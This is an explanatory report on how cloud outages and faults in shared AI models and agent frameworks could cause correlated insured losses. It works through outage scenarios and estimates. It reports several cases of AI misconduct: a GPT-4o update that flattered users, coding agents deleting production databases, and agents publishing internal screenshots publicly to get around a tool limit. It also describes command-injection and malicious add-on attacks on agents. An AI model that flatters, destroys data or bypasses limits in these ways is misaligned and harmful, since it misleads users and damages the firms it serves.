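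2 + (3 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.3) = 4.1 days' worth, or about $68,000

The model then applies an 8-hour waiting period as a deductible, which removes a third of a day's loss and leaves a payment of about $63,000, well within the limit of most policies. But according to the rates Lloyd's and AIR used, only 11% of wholesalers and retailers of this size had cyber insurance, so an average firm adds about $6,900 to the insured total.

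In a scenario where the largest cloud provider fails for 3 to 6 days, the economic loss is $14.7 billion. Insurers would pay $12.7 billion if every firm were insured, but they pay $2.75 billion because few firms have bought cover. The low number of buyers therefore protects insurers far more than policy terms do, and the same outage will cost insurers more as more firms buy cover.

To total the losses across all firms, Lloyd's and AIR ran thousands of simulations with different recovery and backup times. They set a correlation of 0.49 between firms' recovery times because providers tend to restore service to many customers at once. The $14.7 billion estimate has a 95% range of $11.3 billion to $19.0 billion. That range applies only if every region fails and electronic sales stop, so the true uncertainty is much wider.

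The last step is to attach a probability, which Lloyd's and AIR did not do. But they examined 74 outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft Azure and Rackspace from 2009 to 2015. Twelve lasted at least half a day, and five lasted at least a day and a half. The longest, at AWS in 2011, lasted three and a half days. Only two of the 74 affected every region, and neither lasted more than half a day. None of the outages matched the 3-to-6-day scenario in both reach and length.

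Extending the record back to 2009 would not show how often such an outage occurs. If no leading provider has had one in those roughly 18 years, the average rate could still, by the standard 95% test, be either one every six years or one every thousand years. Insurers therefore have to use judgement to decide whether the scenario belongs inside or outside their 1-in-200-year loss.

| Step | What data can supply | What the modeller has to judge |
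|---|---|---|
| Map dependence | Suppliers visible from outside, market shares | How much of each firm's work needs the provider |
| Specify the failure | Causes and lengths of past outages | Which regions fail, for how long, and how service returns |
| Estimate loss per day | Turnover, profit ratios, electronic sales | How many sales are lost and how many only delayed |
| Apply policy terms | Samples of limits, waiting periods and purchase rates | Whether each policy covers this cause |
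| Sum over firms | Number and size of firms | How closely recovery times move together |
| Attach a probability | Frequency of short outages | Frequency of outages longer than any on record |

### What the scenarios cost

Lloyd's and AIR ranked the providers by market share but did not name them. Lloyd's press release of 23 January 2018, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, led with the $14.7 billion loss, rounded to $15 billion.

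A much newer scenario covers email. After Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for a day in November 2026, the analytics company Cyberwrite calculated the effect of every customer earning nothing for 24 hours. Hinton (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* that Cyberwrite scanned a random sample of 50,000 companies and found that 25,059 used the service.

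| Scenario | Length | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US cloud provider (2018) | 0.5–1 day | $5.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Largest US cloud provider (2018) | 3–6 days | $14.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Largest US cloud provider (2018) | 5.5–11 days | $23.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Third-largest provider (2018) | 3–6 days | $6.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 15th-largest provider (2018) | 3–6 days | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
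| Exchange Online (2026) | 24 hours | $7.4–8.5 billion | $740–850 million |

The 2018 figures assume an 8-hour waiting period and count only policies that explicitly cover cyber losses. Raising the waiting period to 24 hours reduces the insured loss by 37% in the shortest outage, 15% in the middle one and 8% in the longest. All the insured losses are far below the roughly $35 billion that CyberCube's model gives as the 1-in-200-year loss for all cyber insurance.

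Cyberwrite had better data for the first step than Lloyd's and AIR. Some companies route their email through a security service that hides their email provider, but Cyberwrite could often identify the provider anyway. Exchange Online's share was 50.1%, and it would rise only to 52.6% if every company Cyberwrite couldn't classify also used it. The share varied from 31% in Spain to 71% in Australia, so a global figure would mislead an insurer that sells mainly in one country.

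Companies with revenue of at least $1 billion accounted for 4% of the Exchange Online customers in the sample but more than 70% of the modelled loss. An insurer of small businesses could therefore have thousands of affected policyholders and still pay less than an insurer with a few dozen large ones.

Cyberwrite calls its estimate of insured losses an upper bound, but Hinton describes the calculation as covering the sampled companies. Unless Cyberwrite scaled the result up, it can't be an upper bound for the world market. At least one other company's range for the real outage extends well above Cyberwrite's figure.

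### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a partial outage in its busiest region, Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

In this system, a program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, and programs called Enactors put them into use. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate data-centre zones so the system would survive the loss of one. That night, one Enactor fell far behind while applying an old list. Another applied a newer list and then began deleting outdated ones. Just before the deletion, the slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old list, which was now in use, leaving DynamoDB in that region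 with no address. The programs couldn't repair this, so engineers did it by hand.

DynamoDB was available again in less than three hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. That system then failed under the backlog, and customers had trouble starting new servers until the following afternoon. AWS says the event ended 14 and a half hours after it began.

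A scenario with a single duration cannot describe this outage well. A firm that needed only the database was down for under three hours, and servers that were already running kept working throughout. A firm that had to start new servers could have had problems for 14 hours.

CyberCube estimated that the AWS outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones, and would cost insurers $38 million to $581 million. It expected most outcomes to fall near the low end, and the headline of Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts the likely loss at about $40 million. That is about 4% of the $1.08 billion insurers would lose in the Lloyd's scenario if the largest provider failed for half a day to a day. It is also half of the $80 million that Lloyd's and AIR calculated for an equally long failure of the 15th-largest provider.

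The main reason is that the failure was partial, affecting only some services in one region. The database failed in the middle of the American night and returned before most waiting periods had run out. Connection errors continued through the American working day, but only for some customers.

CyberCube also expected AWS to reimburse customers, and thought that some firms would not bother to claim for such a short outage. Reimbursement is probably the weaker reason. Lloyd's and AIR found that cloud providers rarely pay cash after an outage. Providers usually give credits worth a percentage of the customer's fees, and these credits may be tiny compared with the customer's lost income.

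Microsoft had an outage nine days later, after what Actuarial Review calls an inadvertent configuration change to Azure Front Door, a network that delivers websites and applications. The outage lasted eight hours, just long enough to reach the end of a typical waiting period. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes it as apparently less disruptive than the AWS outage.

### One Microsoft outage, many estimates

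The November 2026 outage was longer and more widespread. Most Exchange Online users couldn't open their mailboxes from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November until 11:10 a.m. the next day. The outage also disrupted Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, so some firms lost access to an AI tool even though no AI model had failed.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load. That day, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and it would have caused no disruption without the defect. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reported that more than 80% of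 the gateway servers stopped responding at the worst point.

In its preliminary review, Microsoft had linked the defect to a software fix for the gateways. The fix had been rolling out for more than three months without visible trouble, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). Like CrowdStrike's faulty sensor code, the fix caused no harm until something triggered the fault.

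Estimates of the insured loss appeared within days. Howard (2026) collects four in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*. Hinton adds one from the modelling company Kovrr, and Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports one from the investment manager Euler ILS Partners.

| Company | Estimated insured loss |
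|---|---|
| Marsh Re (reinsurance broker) | "Minimal" |
| CyberCube | Most likely under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS (rating agency) | $300–500 million |
| Kovrr | $700 million, with a range of $300 million to $1.4 billion |
| Acrisure (insurance broker) | $700 million |
| Euler ILS Partners | $100 million to $1 billion |

Kovrr's central figure is more than seven times the most that CyberCube considered likely. Acrisure's figure matches Kovrr's exactly, so it may not be a separate estimate.

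Part of the spread comes from how each company measures the outage. Microsoft counts just under 24 hours, while CyberCube counts about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in all. If a policy deducts a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer pays for about 6, 12 or 26 hours, depending on which length applies. The definition can therefore change the payment more than fourfold.

The companies also disagree about how much income a firm loses when its email stops. In Cyberwrite's stress test, a firm earns no income while its email is down. CyberCube expected small losses because reports of the outage described mainly inconvenience and lost productivity, and most firms had workarounds. Nir Perry, Cyberwrite's chief executive, accepts that most companies kept trading but lists exceptions, such as freight brokers taking same-day bookings and wholesalers who receive orders by email.

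Perry expects the share of customers affected to explain much of the remaining difference between low and high estimates. Policy wording also matters, as it did after the CrowdStrike outage. For example, a policy that covers only named suppliers pays nothing unless Microsoft is one of them.

Cyberwrite lists five conditions between an outage and an insured loss: how many customers the outage affects, whether the policy covers the cause, the waiting period, the income a firm can prove it lost, and the policy's limits and retentions. If two modellers differed by a factor of 1.5 on each, always in the same direction, their estimates would differ by a factor of 7.6. Two companies can therefore make similar assumptions and still arrive at estimates of $90 million and $700 million.

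The estimates also had different purposes. Perry says that CyberCube and Marsh Re estimated the claims they expected, while Cyberwrite assumed complete dependence on email in a stress test meant to find the most an insurer should plan for. An insurer that compared the two figures directly would mistake this difference in purpose for a disagreement about the outage.

Only claims can show which estimate of the actual loss was closest. At least one broker had received notices of claims by 13 November, but firms need time to prove lost income. According to Willard, even a $1 billion loss would be well below the level that would trigger cyber catastrophe bonds, whose investors take on part of insurers' extreme losses.

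### Too pessimistic, or not yet tested?

There is a strong case that the scenarios exaggerate losses from short outages. The AWS and Microsoft failures each lasted between half a day and a day, which makes them comparable to the shortest Lloyd's scenario in length, though not in reach. Even the top of CyberCube's range for the AWS loss is only about half the modelled loss, although more firms now use the cloud and buy cyber insurance than in 2018, which should have made the real losses larger than the modelled ones.

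The Microsoft outage is evidence about the loss per hour. It affected most users of the service for a day, so limited reach is a less convincing explanation for low claims. If CyberCube's estimate is right, losses stayed small because firms kept earning money without email. A model that treats every electronic order as lost would not account for this. But email is easier to replace for a day than the servers that run a web shop or a payment system, so the outage can't show what would happen if those servers failed everywhere.

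The objection is much weaker for long outages because of the waiting-period effect in the earlier example of the distribution company. If the waiting period counts as a deductible and lasts 12 hours, a five-day outage costs the insurer 43 times as much as a 14.5-hour one, unless the loss reaches the policy limit. With an 8-hour waiting period, it costs 17 times as much.

Applying those multiples to the $40 million AWS loss gives roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion for a five-day failure of the same services in one region. This estimate is rough because policy limits and backups would reduce the total, while firms that recovered within the waiting period in October 2025 would add to it. Still, a $40 million loss from a short regional outage is consistent with a loss in the billions from a long failure of a whole provider.

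Nobody knows whether a firm's daily loss would rise or fall as an outage continued. Lloyd's and AIR assumed it falls, because more firms get a backup working each day. But it could rise for a distributor that manages with telephone orders for one day, then runs out of stock after five days and starts losing customers for good.

Some disruptions have lasted longer, but they were partial. Suped, a company that sells email tools, describes one at Microsoft 365 that began on 31 August 2026 and did not fully end until 3 September. In a notice apparently about the same disruption, George Mason University told users to expect missing content, repeated retries and timeouts "rather than a complete platform outage". An insurer would have trouble deciding how many hours of such a disruption to count as interruption.

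The evidence therefore supports reducing the modelled losses for outages of up to a day, probably by a large factor, but not applying the same reduction to outages of several days. Although the scenarios for longer outages make the same doubtful assumption about electronic sales, the waiting periods and quick repairs that protected insurers in 2025 would not help much.

### How separate are a cloud's regions?

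Whether a whole provider can fail at once depends on how independent its regions are. A region is a geographical area in which a provider runs data centres, and it usually contains several zones with separate equipment. Lloyd's and AIR describe a typical customer as running in one zone and switching to another in the same region if the first fails, which is called failover. Failover within a region protects the customer from a fire in one building but not from a fault across the region. To be protected from a regional fault, the customer has to keep a working copy in another region, at extra cost. InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS outage revived a debate among software engineers about whether to do this.

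Separation between regions limited the damage in October 2025. The empty address record didn't spread to DynamoDB outside Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late.

Some failures still affected other regions. Customers who signed in to AWS's control console by certain methods got errors outside the region where the outage began. Customers anywhere in the world who used one common type of login couldn't run queries on Redshift, a data-analysis service, for about an hour and a half, because Redshift was checking those logins through a system in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate users because a system that held account details was returning invalid responses.

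Even a small shared component can make two cloud regions far more likely to fail together. Suppose a firm runs its web shop in two regions, each of which is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If the regions fail independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each region's downtime comes from one control system that serves both, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long. Making the data centres more reliable would barely reduce this shared downtime, because almost all of it comes from the control system.

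Two outages of Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2013 are clearer examples of shared control. In February, Azure failed in every region because new security certificates had not reached its servers before the old ones expired. In October, an update to one component stopped Azure's computing service worldwide. Engineers could not try the update in a few data centres first because Azure could run only one version of that component across its entire cloud.

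In a later case reported by BleepingComputer, a faulty update to Microsoft's central configuration service disrupted Microsoft 365 in several regions for five hours. *Why Localized Failures Go Global*, by Hicks and Collins, examines another Microsoft 365 outage, in which a local infrastructure fault led to a worldwide disruption.

Failover can also spread a fault. During the AWS outage of 2011, a routine change sent traffic through a router that was too small for it, and storage servers in one zone lost contact with the servers that held their backup copies. When the network returned, they all searched for space to make new copies at the same time. They filled the available storage and overloaded a control system that served every zone in the region, so it began to fail in the healthy zones too. The Teams traffic that helped to overload Microsoft's email gateways in November 2026 also arrived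 through a failover. In both cases, a mechanism that works well for one customer or server failed when many needed it at the same time.

These examples make a failure of all regions plausible, but the two outages that stopped Azure in every region each lasted half a day or less. A faulty update can reach every region in minutes, and the provider can often reverse it the same day. A failure of several days would probably require harm in many regions at once that engineers can't simply reverse, such as destroyed data or damaged equipment. An attacker who gained access to a shared control system might be able to cause this. One possible cause of an outage that Lloyd's and AIR list is an insider deliberately deleting large numbers of customers' virtual machines.

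After the October 2025 outage, AWS switched off the programs that update DynamoDB's addresses in every region until it could correct them. All those regions presumably had the same defect, but it caused a failure only when one program ran unusually late at the wrong moment, which was unlikely to happen in two regions on the same night. Separating regions works well against a shared flaw like this, but protects little when the provider sends the same faulty change to every region at once.

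## Faults already seen in shared models and agent frameworks

Model providers have already sent faulty changes to many customers at once, and some of the faults lasted for weeks. But no public record links a fault in a foundation model to large insured losses at many firms. The losses may have been small, or nobody may keep the records that would connect them to the fault. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish accounts of their own failures.

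### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the increase in flattery to training. During training, a model answers many prompts, and OpenAI scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and the April update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

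The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Nagaraj and Lee point out that staged releases limit a fault's reach, but this works only if someone recognises the fault during the early stages. Here, the early users' approval was part of the reason OpenAI released the update to everyone.

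OpenAI knew it had a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, slightly less than the week Trout and colleagues give.

OpenAI did not mention any financial losses in its account. The update went to ChatGPT, so it mainly affected people in conversation, and any claims would probably be against OpenAI, a single policyholder. The same change in agents that approve refunds or negotiate with suppliers could have been much more expensive for insurers, because thousands of firms might have made overgenerous concessions in the same five days.

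### Same model, different exposure

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the models for customers, not in the model weights. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that corrupted the output. The third came from a hidden defect in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a chip.

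A customer's exposure depended heavily on how it reached the model. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the fault affected about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It never affected more than 0.18% of requests made to Claude through Amazon's cloud, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% of those made through Google's. An insurer that put every Sonnet 4 user in one group would have badly misjudged its exposure to this event.

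A fault in a small share of requests can still reach many users, because agents make many requests for each task. If 1% of requests go wrong independently, an agent that needs 50 requests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic opened the log in September, about four weeks after that fault began, and on 12 September added an older model to the list of those affected. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints did not point to a single cause.

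Zeller and Scherer's concern that insurers will fail to recognise shared causes looks justified here. Anthropic ran the servers and received the complaints, yet it took weeks to connect them. An insurer working only from claims forms would probably have taken longer.

### When the agent framework is at fault

In spring 2026, the problem was in Anthropic's agent software. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Customers whose software called the models through the API were unaffected. A firm could therefore use the same model as an affected firm and avoid the problem.

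In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision when users complained about the results. The last change added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set.

The second change is the most relevant to agents that act on their own. If a user left a session idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, to save money when the user returned. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion at every later step. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments then made it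 hard for Anthropic to reproduce.

Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals warned of dangerously poor code. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster than expected, and the company later reset all subscribers' usage limits. These shared losses are small, and Anthropic bore part of the cost.

Larger losses could take longer to appear. Fixing Claude Code did not fix the programs people had written with it in March and April, and a security hole in one of them might go unnoticed for a year. Trout and colleagues expect fast patching to shorten the delay between an AI fault and the resulting claims. Their argument is more convincing for an agent that answers customers than for one that writes software its users will keep.

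### Outages, withdrawals and repair times

Anthropic's status records also show that an ordinary outage can be short. On 18 June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 began returning more errors at about 07:10 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4 Sonnet* (2025) lists the first notice at 08:35 and the end of the incident at 10:18. In November, errors from Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code stopped within an hour of the first notice, according to *Elevated error rates to Sonnet 4.5 on Claude Code* (2025). Neither log includes a cause or an estimate of customers' losses.

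Both outages were shorter than the 8-to-12-hour waiting periods common in cyber insurance, so they should have cost insurers almost nothing in business interruption claims. But they were not isolated. Anthropic's head of reliability, quoted by InfoQ, acknowledged capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August 2025. Trout and colleagues think the big cloud companies have a proven record of resilience, which model providers have yet to establish.

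| Fault | Time until the provider recognised it | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | About 4 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, March 2026 | Complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug, March 2026 | Over a week | 15 days |
| Claude Code's limit on answer length, April 2026 | Within 4 days | 4 days |
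| Claude Sonnet 4 outage, June 2025 | At most 85 minutes | About 3 hours |

The outage ended within hours, while the faults that didn't stop the models from answering lasted for days or weeks. Providers made most of the repairs quickly once they understood the problem, so they spent much of the time recognizing it. An estimate of patching speed based on outages would therefore be far too optimistic for silent faults.

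Trout and colleagues give no example of a model withdrawal that caused losses. The GPT-4o reversal was a mild case of withdrawal, in which OpenAI took about a day to replace a version used by hundreds of millions of people. Most users presumably welcomed the change, but a firm that had spent months testing its agent on a particular version would be less likely to welcome a replacement at a day's notice.

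### Flaws that outsiders can exploit

Security researchers have found several flaws, including the one in Salesforce's Agentforce, that could have harmed every user of an agent product. OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026) describes another, in OpenAI's coding agent, that could have given attackers access to developers' private code. OpenAI fixed it after researchers demonstrated it. Trout and colleagues note that researchers found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them at scale.

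Some flaws are harder to correct centrally. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, maintained by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists a flaw reported in September 2026 in the official Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol. The flaw could have let a malicious server steal login details. Developers build this toolkit into their own programs, so each of them has to install the corrected version. In this respect, the flaw is more like the PHP flaws than the CrowdStrike update.

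In August 2025, attackers used access keys belonging to Drift, a shared AI chat product from the company Salesloft, to steal data from many companies' Salesforce systems. Leung and colleagues point out that such an attack could count at once as a cyber event, a failure of an AI agent and an event excluded from general liability cover.

The Drift attack is the clearest case so far of one AI product leading to losses at many firms. But the attackers needed the product's keys and did not need its model to make an error. Any program trusted with the same keys would have created the same exposure, so the attack gives insurers evidence about shared permissions but little about shared models.

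Leung and colleagues also cite two analyses of a campaign that planted malicious add-ons in the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. One found 1,184 of them. It is unclear from that count how many people installed one or lost anything, and the PHP attacks were hard to assess for the same reason.

### Separate accidents or one tendency?

A Replit agent deleted a production database in 2025. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* The similarity between the two accidents may not reflect a shared tendency, because deleting a production database is the kind of accident that makes the news. Even if agents deleted all sorts of files at random, people would still hear mainly about the databases.

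Two accidents in different products, months apart, may have happened because the agents share a tendency to treat deletion as an acceptable way to finish a job. They may instead have happened because each firm gave an agent more access than it needed, as firms also do with employees and ordinary scripts.

A better example of repeated behaviour came to light in September 2026. PointGuard AI lists more than 13,000 internal screenshots that coding agents had published in public code repositories to get around a limit in their tools. The screenshots exposed billing records and unreleased features from more than 300 organisations. The agents met the same obstacle and took the same bad shortcut, much as the coding agents in the missile-defence experiment made the same circle mistake.

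This is closer than the database deletions to a correlated loss caused by how agents behave. Even if the agents published the screenshots at different times, hundreds of organisations could learn about them in the same week. Under many cyber policies, coverage depends on when the policyholder discovers the incident. A steady tendency, although predictable in the earlier mathematics, could therefore produce many claims at once if nobody noticed it for months.

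OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a study by the security company GitGuardian, which found that code changes made with AI tools, notably Claude Code, leaked passwords and access keys twice as often as changes by human developers in 2025. Nearly 29 million such secrets became public that year, 34% more than the year before. Because the study compares leak rates, it is more useful than a list of accidents, but it doesn't isolate the model's effect. People who use AI tools may be less experienced or may work on different kinds of projects.

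To separate a model's tendency from local mistakes, an investigator would need the same details that would help an insurer connect scattered claims: the model version, instructions and permissions. For each accident, the investigator would also need to know:

- the agent framework, the task and the steps the agent took;
- whether a person approved the action, and whether a backup limited the damage;
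- how many similar tasks the same version completed without an accident.

The last item is the hardest to obtain and the most important. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each complete a million tasks in which they could delete data. The old one causes 10 wrongful deletions and the new one 30. If the versions were equally dangerous, the new one would do at least this badly by comparison only about 0.1% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the update increased the risk. An insurer that covers a fifth of those tasks might see 2 wrongful deletions from the old version and 6 from the new one. Chance alone would produce a result at least that unfavourable to the new version about 14% of the time, so the insurer would have no good reason to suspect the update, even though it tripled the risk.

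The comparison should also include other models over the same period. If deletions by agents using those models tripled too, the cause is more likely to be something outside the model, such as firms granting agents wider permissions.

Investigators could also replay the accident by rebuilding the task in a safe copy of the firm's system and running it, say, 100 times on the same model version and 100 times on others. If only the original version deleted the database repeatedly, its tendencies would be the likely cause. If every model did, the cause would more likely be the instructions or permissions. A single deletion in 100 runs would look more like the variation between attempts that *Capable but Unreliable* found. Investigators could not run this test after the provider retires the version, unless the provider keeps a copy for them.

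### Why incident lists can't give rates

Public collections now contain thousands of AI incidents, but they mostly lack these details. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main analysis links each incident to the provider and the user of the AI system, but not to the provider of a general-purpose model inside it. Including those providers in a separate check did not change the results. At least some incidents can therefore be traced to a model provider, but an investigator would also need the version and date to detect a faulty update.

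*Coverage Without Casualties?*, Leung and colleagues' companion paper, is the most direct attempt to connect incidents with insurance. It matched 3,054 public incidents from 2024–2026 to the group's 55 kinds of AI threat. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three of the insurance products studied explicitly covered it. Seven covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's performance as conditions change, although the collection contained no incidents of it.

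Sorting incidents by threat can reveal a mismatch between the coverage insurers sell and the threats people report, but it can't show whether 50 incidents came from one version of one model or from 50 unrelated systems. Leung and colleagues say the data help show which threats are prevalent and severe, but not how often claims arise or what they cost.

The absence of recorded drift incidents also does not prove that drift is rare. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported cases and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. The media are more likely to report a fake video call that costs a company $25 million than a model that becomes slightly worse at sorting invoices. Silent faults could affect thousands of firms before anyone reacts, but they are among the least likely to appear in these databases.

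Calculating an accident rate requires the number of deployments or tasks as well as a complete list of accidents. If recorded accidents double in a year while use triples, the risk per task has fallen by a third, even though the longer list makes the technology look more dangerous. Trout and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing an index of incidents with an index of usage, and they discuss biases in both. Such a ratio might show a broad trend, but it cannot give the annual chance of a loss at an insured firm.

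Insurance modelers have been similarly cautious. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its categories of loss against 10,037 public cyber incidents and finds that all but one of the incidents fit at least one category. It uses the incidents only to test whether the categories are complete, and explicitly does not estimate claim rates for AI agents from them.

Incident collections often cover different people from those whose losses an insurer wants to predict. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly feature. Insurers' own data have a different gap. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it isn't among the top 20 causes in insurance claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*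 (Hinton, 2026). Allianz's commercial insurance arm says this is partly because many AI losses are classified under cyber, directors' liability or product liability. Employees may also use AI tools without telling anyone.

Michael Daum, a claims expert at Allianz, calls the confirmed losses almost certainly the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but the poor records are equally compatible with there being few unconfirmed losses. The lack of a known catastrophe is not very reassuring either. Even if two years of widespread agent use had truly produced no large correlated loss, an average of up to 1.5 such losses a year would still be consistent with that record at the standard 95% confidence level.

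Incident reporting could provide better records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating insurance risk among the uses of incident reports. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool anonymised data, as airlines and anaesthetists have done, and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. They doubt that developers will voluntarily report near misses that could damage their reputations. The EU's AI Act already requires some incident reports, but regulators will keep much of the information to themselves.

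Insurers could begin by learning more about their own customers. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers cannot currently see which models their policyholders run or whether the safeguards those policyholders describe exist.

### How many firms have a working backup?

The same lack of data weakens the most reassuring argument about shared models. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, but they cite no source for "most". There seems to be no published survey of how many firms have such a backup and have tested it.

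The available figures, such as those from Ramp and from Wang and colleagues, measure how many firms use several models or pay more than one provider, which is easier to measure than whether a firm could switch. A firm that pays two providers has a possible backup, but its invoicing agent may not work immediately on the second provider's model with the same instructions, tools and permissions. Leung and colleagues similarly say that a second source should be "real rather than nominal", and they suggest a failover test as evidence.

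Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of firms have a backup and half of those backups work when needed. If every firm notices an outage, the backups protect 40% of firms. If the fault is silent and only a tenth of firms notice it in the first week, the protected share that week falls to 4%. This drop explains why a backup would have helped much more in the June 2025 outage than during the faults of that August.

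A backup that works for one firm might also fail if every firm needs it at once. By Menlo Ventures' latest figures, Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs. If spending roughly reflects the computing power needed, and all of Anthropic's customers switched at once, the remaining providers would have to handle about 2.2 times their usual load. Trout and colleagues note that today's failover arrangements mainly help individual organisations manage their own load. This could be a serious weakness, since redirected traffic overloaded healthy systems in the cloud outages.

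Trout and colleagues also offer the reassurance that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Past faults only partly support this. The June 2025 outage affected only Sonnet 4, so a customer could have moved to another Claude model. But the faults of August and September 2025 affected versions of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families, and the Claude Code faults of 2026 affected both Sonnet and Opus. Different weights offered little protection in these later cases because the faults were in the software around the models.

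## A shared-model failure worked through as a loss scenario

No model update is known to have made agents destroy data at thousands of firms, so insurers have no such loss to study. A worked example can still show which facts would determine how large one would be. All the numbers in the example are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for a real model.

### One update and 50,000 firms

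Suppose 50,000 firms run agents on one model, and each firm's agents complete 200 tasks a day. Normally, one task in 100 million permanently destroys data, at a cost of $250,000. Together the firms complete 10 million tasks a day, so they have about 37 incidents a year, costing about $9 million in total. These incidents are unrelated, and an insurer covering all the firms could pay for them by charging each firm a little over $180 a year.

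The provider then releases an update that raises the incident rate to one task in 100,000. The agents now cause 100 incidents a day, costing $25 million.

| Assumed case | Incidents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 37 | $9 million |
| Update reaches all firms, and the provider stops it after 2 days | 200 | $50 million |
| Update reaches all firms, and the provider stops it after 14 days | 1,400 | $350 million |
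| Update reaches 5% of firms, and the provider stops it after 2 days | 10 | $2.5 million |

Even in the 14-day case, fewer than 3% of the firms lose data, but the insurer pays as much as it would for 38 years of normal incidents. If such an event happened once every 20 years on average, it would nearly triple the average annual loss, from $9 million to $27 million, and raise the 1-in-200-year loss from about $13 million to about $370 million.

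### Which inputs matter most

The expected loss while the faulty update is running is

firms × share that receive the update × tasks per day × days × chance of permanent loss per task × cost per incident

Suppose the updated agents attempt a wrong deletion in one of every 10,000 tasks, 40% of agents have permission to carry it out, and firms cannot restore the data after 25% of completed deletions. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 100,000 chance that a task causes permanent data loss. Of 1,000 wrong deletions that agents attempt each day, 400 succeed and 100 are permanent.

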